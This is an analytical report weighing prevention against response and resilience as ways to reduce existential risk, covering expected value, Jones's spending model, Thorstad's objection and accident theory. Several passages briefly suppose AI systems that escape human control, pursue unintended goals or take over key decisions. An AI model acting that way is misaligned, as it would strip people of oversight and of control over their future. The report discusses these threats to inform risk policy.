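# Prevention or preparation for failure: where the next unit of effort against existential risk does most good

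## What is being compared when prevention is set against preparation for failure?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Causes that researchers study include asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) outside human control. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts, for example when a laboratory tightens its safety rules or an AI company tests a model before releasing it. Preparation for failure assumes that some catastrophes will start anyway, and aims to contain them or help people survive and rebuild. The two compete for money and skilled people, so a funder has to decide where the next unit of effort does most good.

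In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Isaak Mengesha (2026) finds that the safety policies leading AI companies publish are strong on prevention but weak on what happens when prevention fails. He holds that "preventive investment continues to dominate expected-value calculations for existential risk", but also that accounting for inevitable failures changes "where additional effort has the highest marginal payoff". He thinks the extra effort should build the capacity of institutions to learn from failures and respond to them together. These positions look contradictory at first, because if prevention dominates, the next unit of effort would seem to belong there too.

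### The whole budget and the next dollar

Uncertain outcomes can be compared by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A 10% chance of losing a thousand lives counts the same as a certain loss of a hundred. For a whole programme of work, this calculation gives the total return, which is how much the programme reduces risk compared with having no programme. The marginal return is how much the next unit of money or work would reduce risk when added to what funders already pay for. One programme can have a higher total return than another but a lower marginal return.

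An imaginary country spends $100 million a year on preventing leaks of dangerous pathogens and $1 million on containing them. Prevention has cut the yearly chance of a leak from 10% to 2%. Half of all leaks grow into epidemics, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 1%. It would be 5% without the prevention programme and 1.2% without the containment programme, so prevention reduces the risk far more. But if the country has another $1 million to spend, containment is the better use for it. Laboratories already have the cheap locks, filters and training, so spending the money on prevention would lower the chance of a leak only to 1.99%, and the chance of an epidemic to 0.995%. Spending it on containment would double that budget and cut the share of leaks that become epidemics from half to two fifths, which would lower the chance of an epidemic to 0.8%. The country can therefore justify its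 whole prevention budget and still spend the new money on containment.

With other figures, the new million should go to prevention too. The example only shows that both of Mengesha's statements can be true at once. It depends on diminishing returns, which *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) also relies on: strengthening one defence may be best at first, but once the easy gains there are gone, another defence becomes just as good a use of money.

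Mengesha does not define "dominate" and cites no source for the sentence that contains it. His two statements contradict each other if the word means that every further dollar does most good in prevention, but not if it describes total spending. He also writes that societies probably invest too little in AI safety and that more preventive effort plausibly still has positive marginal returns. This fits the second reading, because a return can be positive and still be lower than the return available elsewhere.

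The two statements may also concern different losses. Mengesha limits his claim that prevention dominates to existential risk, but he does not limit his claim about additional effort in this way. The failures he has in mind range up to "large or even catastrophic societal harm", which is a wider class. A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which humanity may still recover, whereas an existential catastrophe is one from which it cannot. An existential catastrophe need not involve extinction. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, points out that people could survive an irreversible loss of control to AI but remain shut out of decisions about their own future indefinitely. Extra hospital beds might save millions of lives in a pandemic but do almost nothing to reduce the chance of extinction. A funder who counts lives saved in global catastrophes could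 therefore rank those beds very differently from one who counts only existential risk.

Some writers reject expected value as the measure for this comparison. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe rest on personal judgement rather than a record of similar events or a precise model, and that they often differ by orders of magnitude. If they are right, an expected-value calculation showing that prevention dominates is no more reliable than those estimates.

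### Three places to stop a catastrophe

"Preparation for failure" covers two different jobs, response and resilience. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors describe these, together with prevention, as three layers of defence between a hazard and human extinction. Prevention reduces the likelihood that a catastrophe starts. Response reduces the likelihood that a catastrophe, once started, becomes global. Resilience reduces the likelihood that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. A hazard has to get through all three layers to kill everyone, so the chance that it does is the product of its chances of getting through each layer it reaches.

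The layers differ more in the step each one blocks than in when the work is done. Prevention has to be done in advance, but much of the work of response can be too. For example, a vaccine that a government stockpiles ten years before an outbreak belongs to response, because it does nothing to stop the outbreak from starting. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors note that this use of "response" is wider than the United Nations', which covers emergency services and public assistance during a disaster and immediately after it.

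Engineers call this kind of arrangement defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains it using nuclear power. A plant needs highly reliable normal operation, as well as surveillance and an emergency plan in case normal operation fails. An accident happens only when all the protections fail together.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues follow one hazard, a virus that a terrorist group engineers and releases, through all three layers. At the prevention layer, they call it a malicious risk because a small group intends the harm, and the remedies they suggest include combating extremism and restricting access to dangerous information. The group also needs DNA, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes DNA synthesis as a natural place for a safeguard because it is the step at which a digital sequence becomes a molecule that can propagate in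 a living system. Suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but many screening systems have relied largely on similarity to known hazards, and a sequence redesigned with AI may look different enough to pass while keeping the hazardous function. If the sequence passes and the group releases the virus, prevention has failed.

The virus now spreads from person to person, which makes it a cascading risk, one whose damage starts small and grows by itself. That leaves time to act, and because the growth is exponential, early action may achieve far more than the same action later. Health authorities can detect the outbreak, trace contacts, impose quarantines and hand out medicines from stockpiles. A long incubation period makes this harder, because the virus can travel far before anyone recognises the danger. If the authorities fail, the outbreak becomes a global catastrophe.

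To cause extinction, the virus must still reach everyone, including submarine crews, people in disaster shelters and isolated peoples, and it can only go where people carry it. Any survivors would then have to feed themselves and eventually rebuild. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors also consider a slower route to extinction, in which civilisation collapses and never properly recovers, and a later disaster that an advanced society could have avoided kills the survivors. Self-sufficient refuges are one way to strengthen this layer, but Nick Beckstead has argued that new shelters would add little because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already offer protection. The total protection humanity gets from being scattered across the planet may be large even if the marginal shelter adds hardly anything.

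Prevention, response and resilience are not equally feasible for every hazard. A large asteroid impact does global damage almost at once, which leaves little opportunity for response, but deflecting the asteroid beforehand (prevention) and securing food supplies (resilience) may both be feasible. Because "preparation" covers both response and resilience, a single judgement of its value can obscure the fact that one is useless and the other valuable.

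### What "resilience" covers

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors use "resilience" narrowly, to mean the capacity of humanity as a whole to recover from a global catastrophe well enough to survive in the long run. Writers on AI policy tend to mean something else, and they do not all mean the same thing.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines resilience as a society's capacity to adapt to AI, where adaptation means reducing the harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. The paper contrasts adaptation with interventions that change which capabilities companies develop and who gets access to them. A resilient society repeatedly identifies and assesses risks, works out possible responses, carries them out and measures whether they worked.

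Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise such emails, or keep misleading documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less. Hiding the contact details stops the attack before it begins, which on a larger scale would count as prevention in the three-layer framework. Bernardi and colleagues put the dividing line at the spread of the technology, whereas Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put it at the start of the catastrophe.

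Mengesha uses "resilience" in a more institutional sense, to mean "shared learning, coordinated response, and adaptive adjustment". He also calls it robustness, or coordination capacity. He worries that AI companies, regulators and operators of critical infrastructure would enter a crisis without knowing what the others intend to do. His "resilience" is therefore mostly about response, and does not cover whether scattered survivors could rebuild after a worldwide collapse.

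The broadest definitions of societal resilience explicitly include prevention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines it as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms, and "resist" includes making a shock less likely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses much the same list. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) instead divides resilience into short-term coping, longer-term adaptation and the transformation of whole institutions.

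The table below uses the three-layer definitions to reclassify the measures that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives as examples of resilience against biological attack.

| Measure | Function as "resilience" | Main layer in the three-layer framework |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders and checking who the customers are | Resist | Prevention |
| Early detection networks, contact tracing, quarantine | Absorb | Response |
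| Stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and medical equipment | Recover | Response |
| Stronger international biosecurity governance | Adapt | Prevention and response |

None of the four falls mainly under resilience in the narrow sense. A stockpile might help survivors after a global catastrophe, but its main use is to keep an outbreak from becoming one.

A finding that resilience does more good than prevention can therefore depend on how resilience is defined. Suppose a study showed that better screening of DNA orders was the best use of the next million dollars against pandemics. Kapoor and Narayanan, who list such screening as a way to increase resilience in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, could cite the study as evidence for resilience, while Cotton-Barratt and colleagues could cite it as evidence for prevention. The labels also affect funding. Kapoor, Bommasani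 and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected part of the defences against AI risks and want it to become central. A funder who agreed would still have to work out whether that meant screening orders, rehearsing for a crisis or storing food.

Better labels would not remove every difficulty, because some measures work at several layers. Bernardi and colleagues class punishment under avoidance, even though it comes after a crime, because its main effect is to deter people from committing one. Gruetzemacher expects a similar effect with AI, where credible plans for containing a system that has escaped control may lower a hostile system's estimate of its chances of taking over. A measure can also help at one layer and do harm at another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of travel restrictions during a pandemic, which might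 hinder malicious groups but also slow research on a treatment and so weaken resilience.

In this report, prevention, response and resilience keep the meanings that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues gave them, with one extension: resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe becomes existential, whether through extinction or some other permanent loss. Preparation for failure means response and resilience together. A measure belongs to each layer where it lowers the risk, whatever its advocates call it. The capacity Mengesha wants to build is therefore mostly response, but part of it is also prevention, because institutions that learn from one failure may prevent the next.

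## Why is prevention said to dominate when the loss would be permanent?

Engineers have made aircraft safer largely by studying crashes and changing the next design. Prevention is usually put first because nobody could learn this way from an existential catastrophe, which would leave either no people or no way to recover. This is a strong reason to reduce existential risk, but it does not by itself show that prevention is the best way to do so.

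### No second attempt

The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that existential risks "require foresight rather than trial and error". A society can suffer many ordinary disasters and improve after each one, but it has to avoid every existential catastrophe across its whole future.

Near misses are the closest thing to a trial, and Ord describes one from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962 an American warship dropped low-explosive depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The crew had no radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. The captain ordered them to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the group, those two men could have launched it. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board B-59, and he refused. The absence of nuclear war is therefore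 weaker evidence that the arrangements are safe than it seems, because it is partly due to luck.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make the same argument about AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. They expect such AI to take over the most important decisions, after which people could no longer correct it. Developers would therefore have to get its goals right on the first critical try.

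Permanence also makes the loss much larger. A 2026 lecture on the economics of human extinction, published by the Australian Treasury, defines a society's total welfare as a sum over time, in which each year's welfare is multiplied by a survival term that equals one while humanity survives and zero afterwards. A war or pandemic lowers welfare for some years before welfare recovers. Extinction sets the survival term to zero permanently, which removes all the welfare that would have followed.

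Small changes in probability can then be worth a great deal. About eight billion people are alive today, so lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 of them in expectation. Ord also counts the people who might live later. The Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for millions of generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as a Global Priority* (2013), and proposed that people who give equal weight to all times should make reducing existential risk their only priority. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) disputes that rule. The rule would be right if likely futures were either extremely good or nearly worthless, but many actions may improve the long-run future without changing the chance of an existential catastrophe.

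### From "reduce the risk" to "prevention first"

By these arguments, any reduction in the chance of an existential catastrophe is valuable, however it comes about. "Prevention" in Bostrom's title means preventing the existential catastrophe itself, not the first laboratory leak or the first war. A refuge whose inhabitants survive a pandemic and rebuild would therefore count as prevention in Bostrom's sense, although it counts as resilience under the three-layer definitions.

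Suppose a type of disaster has a 10% chance of starting this century. If it starts, it has a 20% chance of becoming global, and if it becomes global, a 5% chance of becoming existential. Multiplying these probabilities gives an existential risk of 0.1%. Lowering any one of them by a tenth of its value reduces the risk to 0.09%. Because the loss becomes permanent only at the last step, its permanence is no reason to prefer preventing the disaster from starting.

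Prevention also spares people the disasters that humanity would have survived, which can be a reason to prefer it. In the example, making the disaster a tenth less likely to start also makes a global catastrophe a tenth less likely, whereas a refuge doesn't change that chance. If two measures cost the same and reduce existential risk equally, a funder who also cares about deaths in disasters that humanity survives should choose the preventive one.

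Disasters short of extinction may also do permanent damage. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* summarises Alexandrie and Eden's response to the claim that killing the last 1% of humanity would be far worse than killing the first 99%. They point out that the claim assumes humanity would fully recover from any lesser disaster, leaving the long-run population unchanged. If recovery is incomplete, stopping survivable disasters also has long-run value, which strengthens the case for prevention and response.

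Some hazards may leave nothing useful to do once they have started. If an AI system that had escaped control could defeat every later defence, prevention would be the only layer that worked. But this would not show that the same is true of pandemics or volcanic eruptions. When a loss would be permanent, each percentage point of risk reduction is very valuable, and only evidence about particular hazards can show which layer achieves it with the least effort.

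### Jones's calculation

Mengesha thinks societies probably underinvest in AI safety, and in support he cites *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones sets future generations aside and asks how much people alive today should pay for their own safety.

He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He then takes the value of roughly $10 million per life that American agencies use to assess safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

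In his model, a typical person divides income y between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk from AI. The catastrophe either happens at the end of a period of T years or never happens. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, V is the value of the life that remains afterwards and β discounts that later value. Jones writes the chance of extinction as

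δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀·exp(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of it that spending can remove. N is the number of people, so Nx is total spending, and α measures how effective the spending is. As spending grows, the exponential term shrinks towards zero and the risk falls towards (1 − φ)δ₀, the residual risk that no amount of spending can remove.

In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half, so the risk cannot fall below 0.5%. Jones sets α by assuming that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. That spending would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it only to 0.625%.

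The best level of spending satisfies a first-order condition, which holds when a little more spending would do exactly as much harm as good:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming slightly less. The right side is the fall in risk that the same money buys, multiplied by the discounted value of the life it protects. For Jones's risk function, −δ′(x) equals αNφδ₀·exp(−αNx), so each further dollar buys a smaller fall in risk. Each further dollar also takes away more satisfaction, because the person has less left to consume. The person should keep spending until the two sides are equal.

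With the baseline figures, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. This lowers the risk to 0.67%, removing two thirds of the risk that spending could remove. The next dollar then buys only a third of the risk reduction that the first did. To allow for uncertainty, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The starting risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from none to all, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million and the period from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

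### Why the headline figure is too high

These percentages conflict with another of Jones's estimates. He calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spread over ten years, that is 6% a year, yet optimal spending in the model is 15.8% a year to remove only two thirds of that risk.

The conflict appears to arise because the formula compares the risk reduction from ten years of spending with the consumption people give up in one year. The same figures appear in Jones's slides from August 2025. If both sides cover ten years, the first dollar in the baseline buys safety worth only about 42 cents, and the best level of spending is zero. The simulated average would also fall.

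Spending is still justified if the risk is higher or if people not yet born are given some weight. In one variant, Jones counts a single future generation as large as today's population, which triples the value of survival and makes the first dollar worth about $1.25. If the starting risk is 5%, the lower of the two median answers in the survey of AI researchers that he cites, the first dollar is worth about $2 even without future generations. Jones's slides end with a more modest proposal than his model's. He finds it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year.

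Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion with a different model. In their model, a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to avoid extinction by AI, even when the risk is low. If the risk cannot fall to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop AI at all.

### What the residual risk does to the answer

The error in the units does not change the structure of Jones's model, and the structure matters more for comparing prevention with preparation. The residual risk (1 − φ)δ₀ is a constant, so it drops out of the first-order condition. The starting risk δ₀ and the removable share φ appear in that condition only as their product φδ₀, the amount of risk that spending can remove. Optimal spending is therefore the same for a 1% risk that is half removable as for a 0.5% risk that is wholly removable.

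Halving the removable share therefore has the same effect as halving the starting risk. In Jones's calculation, either change lowers the best level of spending from 15.8% to 8.3% of GDP. If the removable share falls from a half to a tenth, the best level of spending is zero, even though the starting risk is still 1%.

In this model, Mengesha's claim that some failures are inevitable is a reason to spend less on prevention if it means that part of a known danger, which researchers had hoped to remove, cannot be removed. The removable risk is then smaller, so the best level of spending falls. If the claim means instead that there is a new danger nobody can reduce, on top of those already known, the removable risk has not changed and the best level of spending stays the same.

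How much risk can be removed also depends on what the money can be spent on. Jones calls all of it "mitigation" and does not separate prevention from response or resilience. The possible measures in his slides are mostly preventive, such as slowing down, investing in safety research and concentrating on narrow AI for purposes like medicine. But his opening comparison is an example of response, because Americans gave up 4% of GDP after the virus had begun to spread. In principle x could pay for all three, and response or resilience might remove risk that prevention cannot.

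In the Australian Treasury lecture, the chance of extinction rises with a society's stock of dangerous capabilities and falls with its defensive capacity. Mitigation can work on either, by restricting access to a dangerous technology or by building the means to withstand its misuse.

Mengesha's statement that the world spends too little on AI safety is therefore supported by Jones's model only if the risk is higher than in the baseline or the welfare of future people is included. The model does not show that prevention is better than the other layers, because it does not include a choice between them. A funder would need a different calculation to decide how to divide a budget between layers.

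### Thorstad's objection

Jones's argument concerns people alive today, but the claim that reducing existential risk is worth vastly more than other good causes depends on the generations who might follow. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this claim is weaker than it looks. He starts from a model that Ord himself developed. The abstract of Ord's *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014) describes the value of reducing existential risk under that model as "large, but not overwhelming".

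Suppose every century of human life has the same value v and the same chance r of extinction. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i. The expected value of the future is v multiplied by the sum of these chances, which comes to v(1 − r)/r. The future is therefore worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose that an action lowers this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f·r. Survival brings the value of this century, v, plus the expected value of all later ones, v(1 − r)/r, and the two add up to v/r. The gain from the action is therefore

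f·r × v/r = f·v

The risk r cancels out, so halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century. Halving the higher risk lowers the probability of catastrophe by more, but the future it saves is shorter, because another catastrophe will probably come soon. Even removing this century's risk entirely gains no more than v.

That is still a large benefit. Lowering the risk by a thousandth of its present level would be worth as much as five weeks of life for the whole world. But a tiny reduction in risk no longer always outweighs everything else. For example, Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more than an action whose value is one trillionth of a century.

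Halving a 20% risk removes ten percentage points, while halving a 2% risk removes only one. The larger cut does not count for more, because each point is worth less when the risk is higher. A one-point cut is worth 0.01 × v/r, which is half a century when the risk is 2% but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

The value of later centuries might also grow, as populations increase and lives improve. If the hundredth century is worth a hundred times as much as the first, and the others in proportion, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f·v/r. A 10% cut is then worth half as much as the first century when the risk is 20% per century, and five times as much as the first century when it is 2%. Faster growth raises both figures and widens the gap between them, because a constant high risk makes humanity unlikely to reach the later centuries, however valuable they would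 be.

Thorstad's objection does not apply to measures whose benefits to people alive now justify their cost. It therefore does little to weaken an argument like Jones's, but it greatly weakens one that multiplies a small probability by trillions of future lives.

### Is the danger temporary?

The main reply is that the risk will not stay constant. Ord, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, thinks humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which people have the power to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. If they survive long enough to learn, he thinks, the risk will fall. The value of helping humanity through this period would then include the long, safe future that follows.

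The table shows the value Thorstad calculated for cutting this century's risk by a tenth. Values are measured in centuries like the present one and assume a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period. If risk did not fall later, the value would be 0.1.

| Risk per century after the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
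| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The reply works only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. If the danger lasts two centuries, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving it, and the future after that may last thousands of centuries. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, the chance of survival is about one in 70,000, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth hardly helps.

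Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far, so fast. He examines three reasons for expecting it to:

- **Growing wisdom.** Humanity might become more united and more patient. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting them into one actor would make survival at most about twenty times as important to whoever decides. Thorstad thinks the reply needs far more than that.
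- **Growing wealth.** The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that most of the risk comes from new technology rather than from consumption, and that countries may not spend what they ought to, since each gains when others pay.
- **Settling other planets.** This would protect against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks together at one in ten thousand over the next century, against one in six for existential risk as a whole. A few colonists on Mars would be little protection against a hostile AI that already controlled the Earth.

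These objections show that nobody has made a detailed case for a rapid fall in risk, but they don't show that it won't happen. A reader commenting on the online forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* points out that engineers routinely cut the failure rates of aircraft and satellites by enormous factors, and thinks that even a risk of 0.01% per century is too pessimistic for a civilisation that is trying to survive. Thorstad also leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks. This is a significant gap, because few other proposals could reduce risk both greatly and quickly.

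Even a modest probability that we live in a time of perils restores much of the value of reducing risk. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, and that otherwise it stays at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by 10% is then worth about 16 centuries in expectation. The case for reducing existential risk for the sake of future generations therefore depends heavily on a forecast about later centuries, and there is little evidence for or against that forecast.

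### Every layer, and measures that last

Thorstad's objection applies equally to prevention and preparation. In his model, the risk r is the chance that every step leading to existential catastrophe occurs. A one-tenth cut in the chance that a catastrophe starts lowers r by a tenth, and so does a one-tenth cut in the chance that a global catastrophe becomes existential. Both cuts gain 0.1v if the risk stays constant, and the same larger amount if the danger is temporary. The dispute over the time of perils can therefore affect how much a society should spend on existential risk, but it cannot settle which layer should get the money.

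It does affect how long a measure should last. If the risk is constant, removing it completely for N centuries gains N·v, so ten safe centuries are worth ten times as much as one. A measure that cuts the risk by a fraction f in every future century gains f/(1 − f) × v/r. With a risk of 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth five ninths of a century, more than five times as much as the same cut for this century alone. A permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries.

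Lasting measures also do better if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of the first two centuries and 0.01% per century after that. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 160 centuries, as in the table, while a 10% cut in both dangerous centuries is worth about 324.

Estimates of large benefits sometimes assume, without stating it, that a reduction in risk will last. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad criticises calculations that use the cumulative risk over a long future when they should use the risk in a single period. Cutting one percentage point from the chance that humanity ever goes extinct is far harder than cutting one point from this century's chance, because a humanity that survives this century could still go extinct in a later one.

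Prevention and preparation each include both short-lived and lasting measures. Among preventive measures, the direct effect of a company's safety test on one AI model may end when the next model replaces it, while a treaty that keeps a dangerous technology out of use may last for generations. Among preparations, a stock of medicines expires, while a self-sufficient refuge could protect people for as long as someone maintains it. The institutions for learning and coordination that Mengesha wants could also do more good by lasting. Thorstad finds it plausible that institutions founded now could reduce risk for several centuries, but not that they or their successors would still be doing so in millions of years.

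## Which failures are inevitable, and do they include existential ones?

The case for preparation rests on what Mengesha calls "inevitable failures". Mengesha observes that even prevention that is about 99% reliable is unlikely to contain every hazard in a complex system of people and technology. The phrase can be read as three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that some safeguard will fail somewhere, though the failure may do no harm. A researcher can establish this claim with only a rough idea of how often a safeguard fails and how often people rely on it.

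A stronger claim is that some catastrophe has a residual risk, which no feasible amount of prevention can remove. Past failures do not establish this, because better measures might have stopped them. The claim needs a reason to think that every feasible measure leaves some route to the catastrophe open. The AI researcher Tegan Maharaj once thought that people might be able to guarantee avoiding every AI disaster but no longer does, which is close to this claim (*Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, 2025). The size of a residual risk also matters, since it could be one in ten or one in a billion.

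The strongest claim, that an existential catastrophe will happen, requires evidence that prevention, response and resilience will all fail against the same hazard, not just that they could.

### A safeguard that works 99% of the time

Suppose a safeguard holds on 99% of the occasions when people rely on it, and that each occasion is independent of the others. The chance that it holds n times in a row is 0.99^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

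1 − 0.99^n

If a safeguard has a 1% chance of failing on each independent occasion, the chance of at least one failure is about 50% over 69 occasions, 63% over 100, and 99.996% over 1,000. To keep that chance to 1% over 100 occasions, the safeguard would have to fail only about once in 10,000 occasions.

These are chances that a safeguard fails, not that a catastrophe follows. If one failure in a thousand leads to a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe over 100 occasions is only 0.1%.

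Failures may also share a cause. Suppose 100 laboratories install the same air filter, and there is a 1% chance of a design flaw that makes every filter fail. Each filter is still 99% reliable, but the chance of at least one failure is 1%, compared with 63% if the filters failed independently. If the flaw exists, however, all 100 laboratories leak. Partial dependence gives a figure in between. If the filter's true failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the average is still 1%, and the chance of at least one failure in 100 uses is 47%.

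Dependence has the opposite effect when several safeguards protect against one hazard. If two independent safeguards each fail 1% of the time, both will fail together about once in 10,000 occasions, so the chance of a joint failure over 100 occasions is about 1%. If whatever defeats one also defeats the other, the second adds no protection and that chance returns to 63%. The space shuttle Challenger had a backup for the rubber seal that failed in 1986. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the first seal's failure led to the second's. Confidence in the backup had also helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather.

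Learning from failures makes further ones rarer, but it does not change the 63% chance of at least one, because the learning starts only after the first failure. With a constant failure rate of 1%, the chance of two or more failures in 100 occasions is 26%. That chance falls to 15% if engineers halve the rate after the first failure, and to under 4% if they cut the rate to a tenth.

Safeguards against an existential catastrophe have to be improved before one happens, using lessons from tests, near misses and smaller accidents. This is partly why some writers worry about postponing small failures. With steady improvement, failure may not be inevitable. If a safeguard has a 1% chance of failing on the first occasion, and engineers cut that chance by a twentieth of its current value after each occasion, whether or not anything went wrong, the chance that it ever fails is at most about 18%, however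 many occasions follow.

### When a small risk becomes a certainty

The same reasoning applies to existential risk over many centuries. If the risk per century never falls below some fixed level above zero, an existential catastrophe is certain in the long run. At 0.1% per century, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 centuries and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

An existential catastrophe is not inevitable if the risk falls fast enough, even if it never reaches zero. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and halves every century after that. The chance that humanity survives every century is then about 65%. In general, permanent survival remains possible if the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite total and no single century makes catastrophe certain. Ord and Thorstad disagree about whether the risk will fall that fast.

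Over shorter periods, even people who are very worried about AI tend to offer probabilities or conditional predictions. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, are more pessimistic. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), they expect human extinction if anyone uses methods like today's to build AI far more capable than people. They think sufficiently aggressive government action could avert this, and they want governments to act before anyone builds such AI.

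RohanS and Owen Cotton-Barratt, the first author of the three-layer framework, disagree about how much rare failures contribute to existential risk. *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026) considers AI systems that do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. RohanS thinks the existential risk would exceed 10% even if developers only ever built such systems, because of what the systems might do on the remaining inputs. Cotton-Barratt replies that most of the risk comes from systems that consistently pursue large unintended goals. He thinks rare lapses make that outcome more likely, but he is unsure by how much. If RohanS is right, the number of times people use AI matters a great deal, because one lapse could cause an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt's view implies that finding out what goals the systems have would reveal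 more about existential risk than counting lapses.

### Accidents that follow from the design

The sociologist Charles Perrow (1999), in *Normal Accidents*, gives a reason to think that engineers could never eliminate failures from some systems, though in others a 1% failure rate might simply mean they have more work to do. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a small local fault and the operators' misunderstanding of the plant's condition quickly led to a crisis.

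Perrow argues that some accidents follow from the way a system is built. He calls these normal accidents, though they may be rare, and blames them on two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines both. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or immediately understand. It has tight coupling when a change in one part rapidly affects many others. In a system with both, several small faults can combine unexpectedly, and the damage spreads before anyone works out what is happening.

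Adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow also cites Chernobyl, where a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. He concludes that nobody should build systems of this kind if their accidents would be extremely serious. His theory therefore supports prevention as well as preparation, since a society can avoid these accidents by not building the system.

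Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers replied that some organisations, which they called high-reliability organisations, run hazardous operations for long periods with very few accidents. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, among others. These organisations prioritise safety, look for small problems, learn from mistakes and let the people who know the equipment make decisions. By Roberts's test, an organisation counts as high-reliability if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

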